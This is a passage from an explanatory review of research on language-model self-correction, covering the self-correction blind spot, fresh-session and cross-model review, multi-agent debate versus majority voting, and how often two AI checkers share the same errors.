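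One of their examples is a puzzle about how many full turns a small circle makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius. The model gave the tempting answer of three, which is the ratio of the two circumferences. On reflection, it confirmed that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula and calculated correctly. The calculation was correct, but the error lay in an assumption that the model never re-examined.

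On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% right without reflection and 27.5% with it, a difference of three questions. Reflection was more useful for translating ambiguous Chinese words, where professional translators' ratings of the translations rose from 3.14 to 3.43 out of 5.

A model that repeats its answer is not necessarily fixated, since a model whose answer is correct should repeat it too. GPT-3.5-Turbo usually got the trick questions wrong, but it may have been unable to do better.

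### How models test their guesses

Wason's number game shows how a model looks for evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues had models play it with a range of hidden rules, such as three odd numbers, or a middle number larger than the other two. In each of 80 games, the model stated a guess, proposed a set of numbers and learned whether the set fitted the hidden rule, and it did this 45 times. As Wason had done, they calculated the ratio of sets that contradicted the current guess to sets that fitted it. They report on eleven models, although this counts three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. (A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers.)

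With ordinary instructions, every model mostly tested sets that fitted its guess. The ratio of tests that contradicted the guess to tests that fitted it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across models. The six of Wason's students who got the rule right at their first announcement averaged 1.79. The models' success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that tested against their own guess more often generally found more of the rules.

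Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One told the model to propose a set that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other asked it to find two rules, DAX and MED, as in the variant by Tweney and colleagues. These are the average success rates:

| | Ordinary instructions | Opposites | DAX and MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
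| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, is an average over the two instructions and applies only to the models with reasoning. A game also counts as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess, so the result doesn't measure whether models settled on the correct rule.

Reasoning models did better, but apparently not because they challenged their guesses more. When the middle-sized Qwen3 model reasoned, its success rate rose from 23% to 34%, while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. The other two Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Reasoning may have helped them generate more possible rules or draw better conclusions from the same kind of test.

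As Klayman and Ha pointed out, positive testing is often sensible, so a low ratio alone is weak evidence of fixation. Another of Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments tests fixation more directly. They trained the smallest Qwen3 model to choose tests as it had under the "opposites" instruction, then gave it difficult competition mathematics. Whenever its answer was wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained model eventually solved 60% of one set of problems and 40% of another, compared with 33% and 30% for the same model without the training. The number game teaches no competition mathematics, so the untrained model had probably been repeating failed approaches when it could have tried others. The largest Qwen3 model improved less, and its gains were not significant.

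### The self-correction blind spot

A more direct way to separate fixation from ignorance is to put the same error in two places. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. A model that corrects the user's error but not the identical error in its own answer must have the knowledge to correct both. In one example, a model asked what 1 + 1 makes replied that the answer was 2 when "The answer is 3" was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting the same sentence when it was in its own answer.

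Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when it has to correct its own error instead of the same error made by a user. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, tested on about 2,000 problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%, though the gap is 52 percentage points.

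Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no information about what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to find the error. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model.

These figures describe planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The errors they caught are clear cases of fixation, since the models had the knowledge to correct them and had not used it. The rest are ambiguous, because a model that misses an error both in its own output and in a user's message may lack the knowledge to correct it or may be repeating the mistake. The blind spot therefore measures how much an error's position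 matters when a model is able to correct it, not how many everyday errors a change of position would fix. That number may be quite small.

It could even shrink as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposed that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. This seems plausible, because when a model makes few careless slips, a larger share of its errors will be ones it cannot correct, but a comparison of three models is weak evidence.

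### Asking the model to check

Tsui did not ask models to look for errors, but Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work and name any mistake. In other versions, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the model's stored memory. They used only problems on which the model had ignored the error without being asked to audit its work, so their results do not show how common the failure is.

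Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the wrong statement 17% of the time when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and 70% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory. Repeating the statement in the model's reasoning made little difference, so repetition alone cannot explain the increase. When Chen and colleagues replaced the audit request with a general remark that earlier thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3%. Labeling the statement as coming from an outside source significantly increased the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

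The labels improved the final answers much less. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, which left less room for improvement. Each combination included only 30 problems, and differences as large as 17 points were not significant, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain. Tsui scored final answers and found a large effect, which suggests that a request to check is enough to make many models recalculate. But when a model corrects an error silently, a human reviewer sees a wrong step next to a right answer and has to work out which one to trust.

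Both experiments planted only errors, so they cannot show whether an outside label would also make models reject correct statements, a problem that reduced the benefit of a second reasoner in several of the human experiments.

### What causes the blind spot?

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, which consists mostly of polished answers that rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several training datasets. The median example in the ordinary datasets contained none. In two datasets produced by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

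To test this explanation, Tsui further trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but the model improved on mathematical problems too, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models, which have seen many such corrections in training, had little or no blind spot.

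Tsui also found that, in two small models, the same error produced different internal activity depending on whether it appeared in the user's message or in the model's answer. Subtracting the average difference from a model's activity while it processed its own error made it correct the error more often. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this difference, so the word probably works through another mechanism.

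A mathematical theory from July 2026, presented in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026), is less convincing. It treats an error as a disturbance that grows or fades as the model writes. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ, their measure of this growth, is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" works if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But this threshold is zero when ρ is 1 and negative when ρ is larger, so any word should remove the blind spot wherever it occurs. To explain the success of "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. They also assume that a user's error reaches the model as text while the model's own error does not, although Tsui inserted both as text.

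The size of the blind spot in the leading models of 2026 is uncertain. Tsui's method requires the researcher to write the beginning of the model's answer, which most closed models do not allow. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, allowed it and had a blind spot of 41.4%. The leading models now reason before they answer, so their blind spot may be much smaller. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error every time, whatever its label. But planted errors are probably easier for such models to catch than their own, so this is only modest evidence that their self-review is reliable.

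### Is a fresh session enough?

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own answer, it might catch them when asked to review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all, and had the same model review the work.

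Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. If a document has five errors and a reviewer reports four problems, two of them real, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%.

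| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, single review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after a first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session clearly outperformed a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). A second self-review is therefore probably better done in a new session, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the same for a first review.

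Even the lead over the second review is less secure than its p-value suggests. The original session's reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, while the fresh sessions' reviews were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors and may have missed correct findings in English. Song ran every condition three times, and the fresh session ranked first only in the first run. After a later audit, Song excluded one run of the single self-review because the records might not have been the model's unedited output. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single review would have been significant.

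On the other hand, the experiment may underestimate how much a fresh session helps. Song added the errors after the model had written the work, so they did not come from the model's own reasoning. A fresh session might help more when an error follows from a wrong assumption early in the conversation, as it did with the rolling circle.

Every type of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The scoring program matched findings to errors by location and keywords, so it may have counted some detected errors as missed. Even so, the same model evidently does not review thoroughly in a fresh session. Starting fresh removes the history but not any gaps in the model's knowledge, which a different model might not share.

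### Is it the same failing as in people?

Language models resemble the people in the swapped-argument experiment, who rejected more of their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate sets of story elements that they or other models had chosen. The models rated sets labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, and after adjustments for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, they did not favour their own. The study shows that recent models are lenient towards work labelled as theirs, but not that they overlook errors in it, because no selection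 of story elements is right or wrong.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and later asked again. In most versions, the model also received advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when that answer was visible. When its first answer was visible and it received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence rose although it had received no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the first answer to another model.

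But the same model lost too much confidence when an adviser disagreed. Suppose it is 75% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 56%. When its first answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would be to about 27%. Supporting advice changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction to opposing advice in GPT-4o. A user who challenges such a model could therefore lead it to abandon a correct answer, and a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

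The causes may also differ. Trouche and colleagues attribute people's laxity to agreement with the conclusion, whoever wrote the argument. That does not explain why a model would correct "The answer is 3" in a user's message but not in its own answer, since the conclusion is identical. Tsui's explanation, that models have seen too few corrections in training, fits this better. The shortage comes from what people write down rather than how they reason, because they tend to publish finished answers and leave out the mistakes they made on the way.

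A remedy that works on people may therefore fail on models, and vice versa. For example, the DAX and MED labels made people much better at Wason's game but lowered the average success of the non-reasoning models.

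## Does a second AI system correct the first by challenging it?

A language model that overlooks errors in its own work might correct them if other models challenged it. In multi-agent debate, several language models, often copies of the same one, read each other's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds.

A debate among three models, or "agents", might have three rounds. In the first, each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. In the second, each receives the question again, along with the other two agents' answers and explanations, and gives an updated answer. The third round repeats the second with the updated answers. The group's final answer is the one most agents give in the third round.

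### Why debate has to beat a vote

Three agents in three rounds produce nine answers, so it is unfair to compare the result with a single answer. A fairer comparison is a majority vote over nine independent answers, with no discussion. Models respond with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If it picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, a vote over nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. (If it is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right 27% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer is more common.)

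Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 small open models and 100 questions per test. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | One answer | Debate, three agents and three rounds | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
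| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the tests but did not beat the vote on any of them by more than chance would explain. On common-sense questions the vote was significantly better. Debate also required processing 3.4 times as much text, because agents have to reread each other's answers. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

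In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared nine versions of a five-agent debate with a method that takes even less computation, a vote over just the five opening answers. With both of the small models they used, the vote had a higher average score over seven tests than the best debate. It scored 76.9% against 73.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 72.4% against 69.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and no debate scored more than 84%. On the other six tests, the vote and the best Qwen debate scored about the same.

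Debate did slightly better in a larger benchmark, *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which compared a cooperative debate among three agents with a vote over five answers on seven text datasets. Debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher than the vote with four models and 0.2 points lower with a fifth. It also used more compute, so a vote over more answers might have closed the gap.

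### Why the average stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Take three identical agents that each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each agent therefore has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After the first round, there are four possibilities:

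| Agents that answered correctly | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 60%, the same as the agents' starting belief. On average, 60% of the answers they read are right, so adding those answers to their weights leaves the expected share unchanged. Choi and colleagues prove that the same holds in every later round. Individual debates move towards the truth or away from it, but the expected belief does not change, as it did not among users of the sycophantic chatbot in the number game.

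The result concerns each agent's belief, but debate can also affect a vote. In the example, a vote over the three opening answers would be right 64.8% of the time. After one round of debate, it would be right 64.2% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and now tend to be wrong together.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. First, each agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, itself included. This is true of identical copies that all read one another. Second, every answer must count equally, whatever reasons come with it. As for the vote, adding voters helps only if the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give.

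The second assumption leaves out the weighing of reasons, which is supposed to make debate useful. Moshman and Geil's student groups did far better on the selection task than a vote would have, because the students could recognize better arguments. The theorem therefore applies only to debaters that count answers without weighing reasons. Real models seem to behave roughly this way, since the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed from round to round.

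### What breaks the result

Expected belief rises if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. If each right answer counted double in the example, the average belief after one round would be 66%.

Choi and colleagues tested the most extreme version of this by using the answer key. Once an agent had given the right answer, it kept that answer for the rest of the debate. In one five-round version, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also tried treating the previous round's majority answer as correct. This raised accuracy to between 75% and 76%, which recovered most of the accuracy lost during debate but was still below that of the plain vote.

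In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' scores into account. They proved that expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds if agents weight answers by confidence and confident answers are more likely to be right. They also made the opening answers more varied by generating ten and keeping five that were as different from each other as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for one model and from 74% to 90% for the other.

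Variety alone did not reliably help. On the full set of academic questions, both models scored lower with it than with the plain vote, perhaps because discarding duplicate answers also discards the information that many attempts agreed. The two changes together beat the plain vote on every test, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

That is the best result for debate so far, but debate used more computation than the vote. Five agents debating for five rounds give 25 answers, while the vote used five answers from a model without the extra training. Training also helped by itself, since the models often beat the vote even when Zhu and colleagues trained them to pick the best answer without reporting confidence. Adding confidence scores improved on this in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than two percentage points.

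The approach also depends on confident answers being more likely to be correct, and Koriat's research suggests they are not when a question misleads most people. A model that is confident in a wrong answer would make the others more likely to adopt its error.

### Talked out of the right answer

In some experiments, debate made models worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote over each team's opening answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

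On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating, by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. Seven did worse on academic questions, and four on school maths. The largest fall, from 40% to 28%, was on academic questions, for a team of one Llama and two Mistrals. Many of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain that way why all ten teams did worse on common-sense questions.

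Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when neither of the other two agreed, which resembles the behaviour of Asch's students. It also fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models lose too much confidence when an adviser disagrees. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these harmful switches, which in many cases became more frequent.

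Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, found that changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about two to one in their debates. They used newer models, which may be better at recognising a good argument. They also found that faulty measurement can make debate look harmful. A long debate can fill the space a model has for text and leave no room for an answer, and the scoring program then marks the missing answer as wrong. In one comparison, debate initially scored 1.84 points below a vote, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after they gave the affected models more space. There is no evidence that this problem affected the results of Wynn and colleagues, but it is a reason to be cautious about older reports of harm.

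Harmful changes are therefore not inevitable. But even when debates corrected more errors than they caused, their final answers were no better than those from a vote.

### Teams of different models

Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models scored slightly lower when they debated than when their answers were put to a vote. Mixed teams seem more promising than copies of one model, which share the same gaps in knowledge. The study assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a statistically significant difference.

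When most of a mixed team started with a wrong answer, debate overturned that majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% in teams of identical models. But voting benefited at least as much from mixing models. This is clearest in 19 combinations of team and test where debate lifted a team of weak or middling models at least ten points above its best member. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average, and voting among the same models gained 16.4.

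Li and colleagues compared teams of different models with teams of identical models. On three text datasets, cooperative debate among three different models averaged 72.9%. Teams of identical models averaged between 63.6% and 72.9%, depending on the model. The mixed team therefore matched the best of these teams and beat the worst by 9.3 points, so using several models is reasonable when it isn't clear which one suits the task.

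In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) used a task that ought to favour mixed teams. Pairs of small models judged whether people's behaviour in short stories fitted the etiquette of one of 75 countries. The models' developers had emphasised different languages, so each model might contain information that the other lacked. Each model commented on the other's decision and then decided again, and a larger model settled any remaining disagreement.

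The result was more accurate than either model alone in 20 of 21 pairs. But the larger model got 79.2% right by itself, and only two pairs matched it. Even without the larger model's help, individual models usually improved after the exchange, so they seemed to benefit from each other. The main results do not include a vote using the same amount of compute, so it is unclear whether the discussion was necessary.

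Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced each other's mistakes. In another 17, one agent gave the right answer, but the procedure for choosing the final answer didn't select it. The sample included only failures, so it doesn't show how often debate goes wrong. It suggests that debates usually fail because no agent challenges the error, rather than because the others ignore a good challenge.

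### Telling a model to object

M3MAD-Bench tests a debate method in which one model has to argue against the other. Liang and colleagues proposed this method as a remedy for "degeneration of thought". On the text datasets, it lowered accuracy with all five models compared with asking the model once. Average accuracy fell from 51.0% to 38.2% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.3% to 63.6% with the stronger Qwen2.5-14B. Cooperative debate raised accuracy with all five models.

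Weak models may be especially bad at telling which of these forced objections are sound. The method also differs from cooperative debate in other ways, such as using two agents instead of three, so the forced disagreement may not explain the whole difference in results.

Playing a role may itself reduce accuracy. When Ferreira and colleagues gave agents invented personalities, such as a Zen master who communicates in riddles, accuracy generally fell. Teams of three nearly identical personalities did worst, losing 7.3 points on common-sense questions, while more varied teams lost less. Playing any role seems to distract small models from the task. The effect was weaker in more capable models, so it may matter little for the leading ones.

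An instruction to disagree may also change what a model writes more than what it concludes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. Some groups contained only GPT-5.6 models, and others included models from other developers. Qian instructed the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile on each turn. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, models ended with the option they started with in at least 92% of cases.

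These were matters of opinion, so keeping the same answer was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment cannot show whether the models would have been as unlikely to correct a factual error, but it shows that a transcript full of disagreement is poor evidence that the models seriously reconsidered their answers.

Multi-Agent Reflexion is a more favourable case. It builds on Reflexion, in which a model attempts a task, learns whether it has failed, writes a note about what went wrong and tries again. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that these notes often repeated the original mistake. They replaced the note-writer with several critics, including a sceptic and a logician, who diagnosed the failure and responded to one another. A judge then combined their comments into advice for the next attempt. The same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, played every role.

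On programming problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% with ordinary Reflexion to 82.6% with several critics. On 100 difficult questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it rose from 44% to 47%, a difference of only three questions. The critics tripled the number of calls to the model, and Ozer and colleagues did not compare them with a vote that used the same number of calls. The programming comparison may also have been uneven, because they describe giving ordinary Reflexion two attempts at each problem and the version with several critics three.

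The critics also had an advantage that a reviewer of new work usually lacks, because they started only after the system was told that an answer was wrong. In one case, that signal was mistaken. Asked which brewery has its headquarters in Escondido, California, the model answered "Stone Brewing Co." The answer key said "Stone Brewing", so the system recorded a failure. On the fifth attempt, the model was still looking for a different answer and ran out of moves without giving one.

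### Asking or asserting?

None of these experiments shows whether it is better for one model to question another or to assert a different answer. In ordinary debate, agents receive rival answers. Wynn and colleagues give a typical instruction, which is to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice". The devil's advocate must take the opposite side. The sceptic in Multi-Agent Reflexion is closer to Socratic questioning, since its instructions include questions such as "What if the premise is wrong?" But it works alongside critics that state the suspected error, and Ozer and colleagues did not test its contribution separately.

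A proper test would use the same challenger, with the same information, on both right and wrong answers. In one condition the challenger would only ask questions, and in the other it would state and defend its own answer. Both conditions would use the same amount of compute. The test would also have to count the right answers that the first model abandoned.

The previous section offers some indirect clues. Adding "Wait" after an error often made a model correct it, although the word contains no alternative answer. A question might do the same when the model already has the knowledge it needs. Questions might also be safer than assertions, because models can overreact strongly to opposing advice. But a model may treat "Are you sure?" as a sign that it is wrong.

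### A different model as reviewer

Debate has to end in one answer, so a correct agent must persuade or outvote the others. In a review, two models can each list the errors they find in a document, and a person can keep both lists and check even the errors that only one model found. The combined list also includes the false alarms from both models.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with the same 150 planted errors, as in the earlier study of fresh sessions. The new reviewers were GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for reviewers that saw only the work, without the original request:

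| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the other models' F1 scores differed significantly from Claude's. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors than Claude did, but they made up a smaller share of the problems it reported. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors than Claude did, so using a different model was evidently not enough to get a better reviewer.

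The benefit appeared when Song combined reviews. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 29 that Claude had missed. Together they found 85 (56.7%). Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), only eight more than the first review alone. The difference between the mixed pair and the two Claude reviews was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

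On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material as well as from its being different from Claude, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The other models seemed most useful on technical tutorials, where all six arrangements with a different reviewer had F1 scores between 30% and 42%, while the four with Claude as reviewer scored between 17% and 25%. On code, Claude had the highest score, at 41%. Each of these categories contained only ten pieces, and Song did not test the differences for significance.

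The other companies' models also produced many false alarms. Across 526 successful reviews, they flagged 1,995 problems that did not match a planted error, or nearly four per review. Some of these may have been real faults already in the work, which the scoring counted as false alarms. But Song classified 187 of them as products of the reviewer's assumptions. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist, presumably because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A human reviewer who trusted such a claim would have changed something that was already right.

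The reviewers rated 70% of the real errors as major or critical, but also 55% of the false alarms, so their ratings were little help in telling the two apart.

This is a small study, and its main result comes from combining reviews after the fact. Claude's three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so a pair's result depends a good deal on which rounds it includes. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude-only pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude-only pair by only two percentage points. All the work came from one model, and nobody checked by hand whether the scoring program had matched the findings to the right errors. As in the earlier study, the program may have undercounted the findings that Claude reported in English.

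Even the best mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have missed only about 54. Some errors are probably hard for any reviewer to spot, and a second model from another company is likely to miss many of the errors the first one missed.

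## How often do two AI systems share the same error?

Error correlation measures how much two checkers' mistakes overlap. It is 0 when they err on the same items only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. In Song's review experiment, the correlation between Claude and GPT-5.4 was about 0.31, calculated from the counts of missed errors.

Anyone who relies on two AI checkers also needs to know the false-agreement rate, the share of false claims that both accept. The person can look more closely at claims the checkers disagree on, but gets no warning about a false claim that both accept.

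### From error rates to false agreement

Let p₁ be the share of false claims that the first checker accepts, and p₂ the share that the second accepts. If their errors are unrelated, the second checker is no more likely to accept a claim that fooled the first than any other false claim, so both accept p₁p₂ of them. The error correlation, r, is the excess over this product, divided by the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

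false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each checker accepts 10% of false claims, the product is 1% and the square root is 9%. With a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 1% + 0.36 × 9% = 4.2%, more than four times the rate for unrelated errors. The table keeps the first checker's rate at 10% and varies the second's.

| Second checker's error rate | Error correlation | False agreement |
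|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

Halving the second checker's error rate helps more here than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the last row, the second checker is less like the first but also less accurate, and the pair does no better than two similar checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time.

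These rates are shares of false claims, not of all claims. If 50 of the 1,000 claims in a report are false, a rate of 4.2% means that both checkers miss about two of them.

### Does it help to choose a model from another family?

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested how 15 open models judged claims from five datasets. The models belonged to five families, which are series of related models such as Llama or Qwen. To compare families, the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones by a model's internal activity. The researchers tried two kinds, which draw the line between true and false differently.

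| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation on both kinds of probe, but false agreement fell by less than a point on one and did not fall on the other. This is partly because two families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs.

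Without them, the part of false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points with mass-mean probes, while the product of the error rates rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1. With logistic probes, the correlation part fell from 4.6 to 4.3 points, but the product of the error rates rose from 3.8 to 4.1 and cancelled out the gain. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families is little help in predicting the rate for a particular pair.

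Accuracy made a larger difference. Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the mass-mean probes, after adjusting both to label claims true equally often. False agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the gap came from the product of the error rates (9.3 against 5.4 points). The part due to correlation was 4.0 points for the answers and 3.7 for the probes. The probes were trained on labelled claims, which gave them an advantage, but the comparison shows that two checkers can share fewer errors even when the part due to correlation barely changes.

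None of these models reasoned before answering, and the leading closed models were not among them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including some leading closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also found a small family effect. On a mixture of easier tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

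### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but a person checking new work doesn't know this. Gorbett and colleagues get around part of this problem by pairing each claim with an opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one of the two is true, so if two checkers each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, even if nobody has worked out which one it is.

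The share of pairs in which both checkers accept both statements is a minimum for the false-agreement rate. Suppose that two checkers judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true statement, so the check establishes a rate of at least 6%. In the other four, they both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

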